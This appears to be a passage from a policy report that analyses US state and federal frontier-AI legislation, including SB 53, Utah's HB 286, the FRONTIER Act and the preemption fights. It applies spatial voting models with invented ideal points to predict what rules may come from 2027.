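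The changes only partly match Newsom's objections. He criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still selects models by computing power, and its revenue test further limits which developers have the main duties. It does more to meet his demand for a law that keeps pace with the technology, because a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions (Goodwin, 2025). The largest concession was to replace duties to prevent harm with duties to disclose, yet Newsom said little about that in his veto message beyond complaining about "stringent standards". The mismatch doesn't rule out bargaining, because a governor who wants a weaker law need not give his real reasons.

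New information is a serious rival explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that, on the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, attributes the bill's disclosure and reporting duties to amendments in the Assembly, the second chamber to consider it. SB 53 therefore grew stricter on its way to the governor. If the legislature had simply learned from the veto what Newsom would accept, it could have included the disclosure duties from the start.

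The report may also have given Newsom a public reason to sign a bill he would have accepted all along. Separating the two accounts requires knowing whether he would have signed SB 53 in 2024, and his message suggests he might have.

Industry's position also changed. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, which it said would have stifled innovation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. But a company has more reason to support a bill that requires less of it, so the endorsement may have been a result of the concessions rather than a separate reason for Newsom to sign.

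### New York and Illinois

New York's governors often avoid a veto by agreeing to sign a bill if the legislature will amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025. According to PYMNTS, the Act requires developers to disclose their risk assessments and their plans to reduce those risks.

This practice can turn a veto player into a proposer. Suppose the legislature wants 10, the governor wants 4, and there is no law. A legislature that knew her position and could make a final offer would pass 8, the most she would sign. If it instead passes 10 and she can make the final offer, she can ask for 4, and the legislature will agree because it prefers 4 to nothing. But she has to trust legislators to pass the amendments later, because she signs the stricter text first.

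Hochul could have wanted as much regulation as the legislature did and still sought amendments to make New York's law more consistent with California's, which was then three months old.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which California's SB 53 does not, so later state laws are not always weaker than earlier ones. Once developers must publish safety frameworks in California, a similar requirement elsewhere adds little work for them, and a later state can concentrate on what California's law lacks. This is a reason to expect some later laws to be stricter even if governors' preferences stay the same.

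### How Utah's bill failed

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, used the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, and send the state a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Large developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

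The sponsor of Utah's HB 286, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, and a House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside days later, and it never got a final vote. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the Senate, but the legislative record kept by the Better Utah Institute shows that it never left the House.

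The White House had no formal veto over the Utah bill, but it could stop the bill by persuading the people who controlled the state House calendar, without winning over a majority. In Groseclose and Snyder's model of vote buying, a large coalition protects a bill because the opponent must win back many members. A large coalition doesn't give that protection if one leader can keep the bill from a vote.

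In Matthews's model, an executive uses a threat to obtain a weaker bill, but the White House did not use its threat this way. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that officials told Fiefia no changes would make the bill acceptable. If they objected to any state law of this kind, he had no concession to offer them.

The timing doesn't prove that the memo stopped the bill, but the House Speaker said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns. State Republicans were divided. The law firm Mintz (2026) quotes Governor Spencer Cox's view that "regulation should be left to the states" and reports that Republican lawmakers signed a joint letter against the pressure on Utah and other states. Defying the White House evidently did not end Fiefia's career. In June, he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote,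 though voters were not judging him on this bill alone.

### Rules that bind other states

Once some states have laws, their voters may want a federal rule for the others. A federal floor displaces only weaker state laws, whereas a ceiling bars stricter ones. Crémer and Palfrey (2002), in *An Equilibrium Model of Federal Mandates*, study floors in a two-stage game. All voters first choose a federal minimum by majority, and then each state chooses its own policy at or above that minimum, also by majority. In the model, a stricter policy in one state also benefits the others, as cleaner air does.

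In an invented example, three states have three voters each. Without a federal rule, each state adopts the ideal point of its middle voter.

| State | Voters' ideal points | State law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 6 | 2 |
| B | 2, 4, 7 | 4 |
| C | 3, 7, 9 | 7 |

Suppose everyone gains slightly when other states have stricter laws. A federal floor at 6 then passes by five votes to four. The voter at 6 in A and the voter at 7 in B support it because it gives them the strict law their own states refuse to pass. All three voters in C support it too, even the one at 3, because C's law stays at 7 and the other states' laws become stricter.

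If stricter laws elsewhere instead harm voters slightly, perhaps by raising prices nationwide, the same voters reject that floor and would accept a ceiling at 3. Crémer and Palfrey's 2002 model has no ceilings, so this half of the example extends their reasoning.

| Proposal | Stricter laws elsewhere help slightly | Stricter laws elsewhere hurt slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at 6 | Passes 5–4 | Fails 2–7 |
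| Ceiling at 3 | Fails 2–7 | Passes 5–4 |

On this reasoning, voters should favour a floor if they think a weak law in one state endangers people in another. A ceiling can win if they think strict states pass costs on to everybody else.

Either rule can go too far. The total distance between the nine voters and their state laws is 16 with no federal rule, 22 with the floor and 21 with the ceiling. *Federal Mandates with Local Agenda Setters* (Crémer and Palfrey, 2000) describes in its abstract the same tendency for floors to be too high and ceilings too low. The floor in the example is worth having only if the benefits that cross state lines exceed the extra 6 points. A floor can also lead strict states to relax their own laws, because they can rely on what other states now have to do.

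Gordon and Landa (2020) point out in *National Conflict in a Federal System* that a state can exceed a federal minimum standard it finds too weak but can't go below one it finds too strict. States that want little regulation therefore have more reason to fight over federal policy. California can get much of what it wants while Congress does nothing, but opponents of its law need Congress to act.

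Both models leave out the compliance costs of companies that operate nationally. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so it may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. In the example, all nine voters would then live under C's law at 7, and a floor at 6 would change nothing. A ceiling at 4 would pass by five votes to four, with support from the voters at 4 or below. The more easily one state can set the rules for everyone, the more reason voters elsewhere have to support a ceiling. This reasoning applies better to safety testing before release, which a company does once, than to a reporting duty that it can perform separately for each state.

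### One rulebook or many?

Supporters of a single national rule argue that separate state laws make companies pay lawyers to reconcile different definitions and deadlines, and let a few large states regulate a national industry. The cost argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because the heaviest duties in California's law and Utah's bill apply only to developers with at least about $500 million in revenue. The two states' thresholds also match, although Utah's bill would have added a requirement for child protection plans.

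Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing to put in their place. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" without federal action. In June 2026, Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. They warned that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia co-chairs a task force through which state lawmakers try to coordinate their bills. HB 286 would have let Utah's AI office create alternative ways to comply if equivalent or stricter federal reporting rules came into force, so that developers would not have to report everything twice.

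## What has blocked a federal frontier-AI law in the United States?

By early December 2026, Congress had apparently not held a floor vote on any bill that would put binding safety duties on frontier developers, so the Senate's 60-vote rule has not yet blocked one. Weak public demand does not obviously explain the lack of a law either. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

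Political scientists have two main theories of how bills die in Congress. Keith Krehbiel focuses on the members whose votes a bill needs to become law, while Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins focus on the leaders who decide whether it gets a vote. The applications to AI below are worked examples and inferences, not published findings.

### Krehbiel's gridlock interval

The model in Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) has no parties. Members have ideal points on a single scale and can amend any bill, so a new law ends up as close to the median member's ideal point as the other pivots allow. The basic model treats Congress as one chamber.

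Suppose the 100 senators are numbered from 1, who wants the weakest AI rules, to 100, who wants the strictest. If a stricter law needs 60 votes to pass, the most reluctant senator it needs is senator 41. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes when everyone is present, so it also requires senator 34. A weaker law also needs 60 votes, and the most reluctant senator it needs is senator 60. Suppose also that, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules, senator 34 is at 3, senator 41 at 4, the median senator at 5 and senator 60 at 6, while the president, who wants very weak rules, is at 1.

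| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | President | | Senator 34 | Senator 41 | Median | Senator 60 | | | | |
| | | | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | | |

The squares mark the gridlock interval, which runs from 3 to 6. If the current law is at 4.5, the median legislator would like to raise it to 5, but the president would veto the change and senator 34 would not vote to override. If the current law is at 5.5, the median legislator would like to lower it, but senator 60 would keep the debate going.

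Laws outside the interval can change. If the law starts at 8, Congress can lower it to 5, and the president will sign. If it starts at 2, senator 34 accepts nothing above 4, so the law moves to 4. If it starts at 0, senator 34 accepts anything up to 6, so Congress can pass the median's preferred 5 over a veto.

The last case is a problem for the claim that the filibuster or the veto explains the lack of a federal law. If policy stood at 0, every pivot who wanted even slight duties would accept at least a small increase. For the model to explain inaction, either a third of the Senate must want no duties at all, or state laws and company commitments must already have moved policy into the gridlock interval.

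Krehbiel tested the model on post-war Congresses. Fewer important laws passed when an election had widened the gridlock interval, and divided government explained little beyond that. He also found that members near the relevant pivot were the most likely to switch sides between successive votes on ending a debate or overriding a veto, as one would expect if presidents and party leaders concentrate on them.

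The Ratepayer Protection Act is a clear case of the Senate's 60-vote rule stopping an AI policy bill. The act, which would have state regulators consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, passed the House by 417 to 3 in September 2026. Senate Democrats then blocked it when a 57–43 vote fell three short of the 60 needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

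### Bills that would divide the majority party

Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party in the House uses its control of committee chairs and the floor schedule to block a floor vote on any bill that would pass despite opposition from most of the party's members.

Suppose nine House members have ideal points from 1 to 9, and the five at 1 to 5 form the majority party. The chamber's median is at 5 and the party's is at 3. If members can amend, any bill that reaches the floor ends up at 5. With the current law at 2, that bill would pass by six votes to three, but the three opponents would be most of the majority party, so its leaders never schedule it. They block change whenever the current law lies between 1 and 5, because the party's median member then prefers the current law to one at 5.

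A party is rolled when a bill passes even though most of the party's members voted against it. Cox and McCubbins found that over more than a century the majority party in the House was rolled on only a few per cent of final votes, and the minority party on far more. Krehbiel replied in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) that a model without party leadership also produces low roll rates for the majority and higher ones for the minority. Low roll rates alone therefore can't show that leaders are blocking bills. Better evidence would be a bill that has majority support in the chamber, divides the majority party, and still gets no vote.

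### Two attempts to attach preemption to a larger bill

In 2025, opponents of state AI laws tried to attach preemption to bills that Congress was likely to pass anyway. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in that summer's budget reconciliation bill. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) describes it as a measure to strip funding from states that enforced AI regulations. Tying the moratorium to funding helped it qualify for reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority.

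In the example with five ideal points, that would make the median decisive instead of senator 60. If state laws were at 5.5, the median at 5 would accept a weaker federal rule, but nothing below 4.5. A ten-year ban on enforcing those laws is much weaker than a rule at 4.5, so its supporters needed members to accept it to get the tax cuts in the same bill.

This worked in the House, which passed its version of the bill under a rule that barred floor amendments, but the Senate allowed them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to strike the moratorium, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, leaving the rest of the bill unchanged. Leaders of a majority party are supposed to prevent such embarrassments, but the Senate's open amendment process for budget bills makes that hard.

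Committee leaders from both parties negotiate the final text of the annual defence bill, and members then usually vote on the whole package without amending it, which protects any provision that gets in. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it alone. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to add preemption to the defence bill for fiscal 2026 failed. The AI provisions in the version that passed in December 2025 instead covered how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

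Neither attempt to override state AI laws offered federal safety duties in exchange. Senators who supported regulation would therefore have given up state laws for nothing, and they could refuse without losing either the budget or the defence bill.

### Can a president change the reversion point?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also reports that the Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July 2026 on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

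An executive order can't repeal a state law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, both made that point immediately. The reversion point therefore stayed the same in the strict legal sense. But legislators bargain based on what they expect to happen, and a lawsuit can change those expectations before any judge rules.

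Suppose a senator at 5 lives under a state law at 6. She accepts only a federal law between 4 and 6. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a court will strike the state law down and leave her with 0, her expected loss without a federal law, counting losses as squared distances, rises from 1 to

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.8.

She now accepts any bill within about 2.4 points of her ideal, from 2.6 to 7.4. The threat makes her more willing to accept either a weak or a strict federal law, so whoever writes the bill benefits.

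Colorado is the best evidence that threats can change state policy. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests that the lawsuits played a part, though Colorado's legislators may have had their own reasons to rewrite the law. The 2024 act was also not a frontier safety law like California's.

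The legislative framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026 had no such effect, because it was only a request to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also did not unite Republican legislators around one kind of preemption. Blackburn's draft bill from the same month would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

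In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Such a promise could still affect a statute. If senators believe the companies will keep it, the outcome they expect without a law rises from, say, 0 to 2. In the example, the strictest law that senator 34 would accept then falls from 6 to 4. Senators who doubt the promise have no reason to make concessions because of it.

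### One draft and up to eight committees

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, formally the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined preemption with binding duties on frontier developers. It also covered workforce programmes, cybersecurity and research, so it might have gone to eight House committees.

Each committee adds another veto. If eight committees each had an independent 80% chance of approving their part, the draft would have a 17% chance of clearing all eight. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but members of the majority party seldom sign one against their own leaders.

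Splitting the draft into separate bills reduced this risk. Saxena's article leaves unclear how many of them the House Science Committee approved. He first writes that the committee approved 11 bills and treats the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill. Later he describes 11 bills in total, each sent to the committee responsible for its subject, and says only those sent to the Science Committee were approved. Eleven may therefore be the total rather than the number the Science Committee approved.

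LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act first to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee, for as long as the Speaker decides. The Speaker can thus limit how long the Science Committee holds the bill, so a committee's veto depends partly on party leaders.

Separating the bills also made trades harder, because a member who would have accepted safety duties in return for research money can now vote for the money and against the duties. Obernolte hoped to avoid this problem by recombining the bills for a single floor vote in December 2026, after the committees had finished with them.

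Committee leaders have an interest in keeping this power. Lau and colleagues cite a November 2026 Semafor report that some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out such a panel.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the duties accumulate with size.

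| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on capabilities and risks with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
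| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed organisation to judge whether risk controls are adequate |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The licensed organisation must judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is harder. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Breaking the main rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

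The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. The section therefore offers supporters of strict rules an emergency power and developers protection from improvised orders.

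Another provision would make the law easier to narrow than to extend. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows a new under secretary of commerce to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. If a more efficient training method produced dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring them under the law, and every pivot would have to agree again. Growth in the industry would still widen the law's coverage, since more developers would pass the existing thresholds each year.

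Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's office, the section targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for minors. State attorneys general could opt in to receive safety reports and sue developers under the federal law.

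This ceiling is narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered all state laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models. But the June freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the July clause has no end date. A state that expects to regulate new kinds of risk might prefer the July version, while one that mainly wants to keep its existing frontier law might prefer to wait out the three-year June freeze.

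### Which theory fits better?

Reactions to the June draft suggest that the main obstacle is preemption, more than the duties the draft would impose. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised its preemption clause, while two technology trade associations supported the draft.

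Both parties were divided. The state lawmakers who asked Congress in June to drop the preemption included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). But Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, told a panel in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits.

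Cox and McCubbins expect leaders to hold back a bill that divides the majority party. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, is part of the leadership as chair of the House Republican Policy Committee, but the bill still did not reach the floor. In September, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

The record contains less evidence that Krehbiel's pivots blocked a federal law. The FRONTIER Act stalled in the House, which has no filibuster. House leaders may have set it aside because they expected the Senate to reject it, but they passed the Ratepayer Protection Act without having secured 60 votes in the Senate.

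However, neither theory has passed a real test. Nobody knows whether the bill had a majority in the House, because members have not voted on it and 107 signatures are far short of the 218 votes needed for a majority of the full House. The House received the bill only on 23 July of an election year. Most bills die in committee, and four months is a short time to tell whether this one was obstructed.

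### A new version after the midterms

The Democratic victory in November 2026 will change who controls the House agenda. In the nine-member example, suppose the member at 5 changes sides, so the five members at 5 to 9 become the majority party. The chamber's median is still 5, but the majority party's median is now 7. The party's leaders will block changes only to laws between 5 and 9, so they will allow a vote on replacing a law at 2.

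On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum standard instead of a maximum, so stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, and that its disclosure and audit duties would extend to recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop its own successors, largely without people). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

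An example suggests why he might refuse. California has a law at 6, Texas has none, and Congress is considering a federal standard at 4. Two legislators, with ideal points at 2 and 7, each add up how far the two states' rules are from their own ideal point.

| Federal law | Rules in California and Texas | Total distance for the legislator at 2 | Total distance for the legislator at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
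| None | 6 and 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Single standard at 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Floor at 4 | 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |

The single standard helps both legislators equally, so they can make a deal, whereas the floor gives all the gains to the legislator at 7. Developers face a similar choice, since a floor would add federal duties without freeing them from stricter state laws. With a floor, trade associations that supported the June draft to get one national rulebook would lose their main reason for supporting it.

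Bargaining models predict that a party about to gain control of the agenda will demand more for its votes, and Trahan's change seems to match this in part. She asked for more once her party had won the House, just before the December session in which Obernolte hoped for a vote. The match is only partial because Democrats knew in June that they might win, and a negotiator who expected that should have asked for more then. The co-chairs of the Democratic commission may have reasoned this way when they rejected the draft, but Trahan had co-written it.

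Democrats also lose less by waiting than the simplest bargaining model assumes. In that model, members divide a sum and get nothing until they agree. Without a federal deal, however, state laws stay in force, and Democrats have just won full control of six more state governments, which could pass frontier laws of their own. Each new state law makes the rules that apply without a deal stricter, so supporters of a national ceiling become more eager to settle. Republicans also have reasons to wait, because a Democratic House will still face the president's veto and the Senate's 60-vote rule.

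Trahan may instead have been trying to satisfy her own party. Axios reported in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework, and state lawmakers in Massachusetts had warned her that a federal law could severely weaken their consumer protections. On this account, she can remain the bill's author only if most Democrats will support it. Obernolte could help distinguish the two explanations by offering much stricter federal duties in return for keeping the ceiling. Trahan might accept if she were holding out for better terms, but she would have to refuse if her party would not tolerate a ceiling at all.

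### The December session

The outgoing Congress did pass one major bill that touched on AI, a law to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which Trump signed on 3 December. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the law also requires new data centres to plan to pay for any increase in electricity demand or build their own power sources. The bill that Senate Democrats had blocked had a similar aim, but this provision was part of a package with Democratic sponsors, including Senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse. Evidently, the 60-vote rule does not stop AI-related laws when the minority has helped to write them.

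Congress had still not settled the defence bill for fiscal 2027 in mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes total defence spending as the hardest dispute, followed by how Congress should respond to possible military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to finish the bill at the same time as the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions would apply to chip exporters, and one proposal would also block remote access from China to the most advanced chips. They would not require frontier developers to test their models or publish safety plans.

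## What do the models predict for frontier-AI rules from 2027?

For the United States, the models predict no stand-alone federal law in 2027 unless President Trump wants stricter rules than the states already impose, or Democrats offer him something he values more. For the EU, they predict tougher use of the existing rules and no new duties before 2028. These predictions are this report's own and appear in no published study. They rely on invented positions on the scale of strictness.

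### Counting votes in the new Congress

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) and The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) both report that Democrats have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026) counts two independents among the 56. Republicans have at least 173 House seats, and three House races were still open in late November.

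| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that Democrats are united and every member votes. If Democrats won all three open seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. House leaders can lose 41 of their own members and still pass a bill, but each Senate Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed. Budget reconciliation would remove the need for four Republican senators, but the president could still veto the bill.

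### Where does the president stand?

Trump's statements are mixed. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) recalls Trump's promise to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that after the election he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but said he did not want regulations to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China.

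On 20 November Trump predicted that he would veto Democratic bills for about a month and then name his terms (The Blaze, *Trump trashes Republicans, says it'll be easier to work with Democrats*, 2026). He was talking mainly about health care and immigration. In September, John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, had said that Trump was "not really dug in" against AI guardrails (Kight, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, also thinks Trump can be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

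The president's administration opposed Utah's bill and set up a task force to sue states, which suggests that he wants weaker rules than the states have. But a president who expects to bargain has a reason to exaggerate how weak he wants the rules to be, so it makes sense to run the models with two different positions for him.

Suppose existing state laws are at 3 on the scale from 0 to 10, large developers follow them nationwide, and each player's loss is the distance between the rules and their ideal point. Democrats at 7 write the bill. Of the Republican senators, ranked from most to least willing to regulate, the fourth is at 4.5 and the eleventh at 3, and the House has the same pivots. A president at 2 would sign nothing stricter than the state laws, and the eleventh Republican would not vote to override him, so no bill would become law. A president at 4 would sign anything up to 5,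 and the fourth Republican would accept anything up to 6, so the law would be at 5.

This result depends heavily on the state laws. Without them, even a president at 2 would sign a federal law at 4. By passing their own laws, California, New York and Illinois may have made it harder for Congress to pass a stricter one.

### Three routes for the United States

| | Negotiated statute | Clause in a must-pass bill | No federal law |
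|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Somewhat above current state laws | One or two modest duties | Rises state by state |
| Scope | Largest developers: safety plans, audits and incident reports | Incident reports, government testing or defence suppliers | Mostly the developers California covers |
| Floor or ceiling | Narrow ceiling, or a floor in return for another concession | Leaves state laws alone | Neither |
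| Sunset clause | On the ceiling | One year in a spending bill, possibly none in a defence bill | None from Congress |
| Evidence against the prediction | Trump signs strict duties with a floor and gets nothing in return | A broad ceiling or a full audit system survives | No further state passes a frontier law in 2027 |

The prediction for a negotiated statute combines the agenda-setter model with a side payment. If the rules rise from 3 to 5, a president at 2 loses two points and a Democrat at 7 gains two. They can agree only if Democrats also concede something that matters more to him than to them. A ceiling on future state laws is an obvious option, but Democrats would probably consider it a large concession. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, opposes a comprehensive federal law that overrides state laws, and 26 attorneys general from both parties asked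 Congress in September to prohibit preemption (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). A ceiling that covered only the subjects of the federal law would be a smaller concession. Democrats could also offer Trump a concession on health care instead and keep the federal rules as a floor that states can exceed.

Democrats who hope to win the presidency in 2028 have a particular reason to want an end date on any ceiling, because 41 senators could protect a permanent one after Trump left office. They have less reason to want an end date on the duties, although Republicans may insist on one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is evidence against this prediction, because Trahan helped write it and its ceiling had no end date.

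A president loses more by vetoing a must-pass bill. Suppose a president at 2 would lose one extra point if the annual defence bill failed. He would sign it even if an AI clause raised the rules from 3 to 4. But he could threaten a veto unless Congress removed the clause, and Democrats want a defence bill too. The clause is therefore likely to survive only if it is too small for anyone to hold up the bill over it. This assumes that both sides would lose about equally from a delay. Democrats could ask for more if Trump needed the bill much more than they did.

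Congress can also use spending bills to decide what agencies may do with their money, a power that Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) emphasises. Such conditions could support a federal testing office or restrict a lawsuit against a state, but they usually lapse with the fiscal year, so they would be a poor substitute for permanent duties on developers.

If neither route works, the states will probably go further. Lau and colleagues count 30 Democratic governors after the election, and the new party majorities make it less likely that a governor will veto a frontier bill. Republican states may act too. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, and that legislators there are considering compulsory audits. States will probably borrow California's thresholds for new laws, because developers already know whether they exceed them. If several states adopted incompatible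 definitions, that would count against this prediction and strengthen the case for a federal ceiling.

### Incidents, divisions and court rulings

The next table shows the strictest federal law that Democrats could pass as assumptions change one at a time. It leaves out side payments and must-pass bills.

| Change | President at 2 | President at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No new law | 5 |
| A serious incident raises every ideal point by 1 | 5, over a veto | 7 |
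| Ten Democratic senators hold out for a superintelligence ban | No new law | No new law |
| A court strikes down all the state laws | 6, over a veto | 7 |
| States tighten their laws from 3 to 4 | No new law | No new law |

The incident would matter most if it moved the eleventh Republican senator from 3 to 4. At 3, this senator prefers the state laws to anything stricter, but at 4 the senator accepts a federal law as strict as 5. Congress could then override a president who still refused to sign, if enough House Republicans moved as well. Supporters would also have less need to offer the president a ceiling. If Congress wanted to act within weeks, it might use a must-pass bill already close to a vote, and states could respond even faster. The prediction fails if a serious incident moves Democrats but not Republicans.

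Democrats are already visibly divided. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) describes proposals ranging from federal technical standards to bank-style charters for AI companies. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new agency is in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If ten senators refused anything less than a pause, the sixtieth vote would have to come from the fourteenth Republican, whom the example places at 2.5.

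House leaders could pass a bill with the votes of 129 Democrats and 89 Republicans. But if the other 130 Democrats opposed it, they would be a majority of their party, and Cox and McCubbins' theory predicts that leaders would refuse to hold a vote. A ceiling could divide the party this way. Smaller clauses in must-pass bills would then be more likely than a full statute, because Democrats could support them without agreeing on a complete regulatory system.

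A court ruling against the state laws might lead to stricter federal rules than the states had. If the ruling left no state rules in force, the eleventh Republican, at 3, would accept a federal law up to 6. If a narrower ruling cut the existing rules only from 3 to 1.5, Congress could pass 4.5 over a veto. Either ruling would also make a ceiling less useful to Trump, since fewer state laws would remain to override. Jones Walker points out that the election did not cancel his executive order on state AI laws or the Justice Department's litigation task force, so such a case remains possible. During appeals, senators might disagree about which rules would survive, which could delay a vote.

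If courts upheld the state laws, states could tighten them with more confidence. In the example, a president at 4 would then be satisfied and would refuse anything stricter, so a statute would again depend on a trade.

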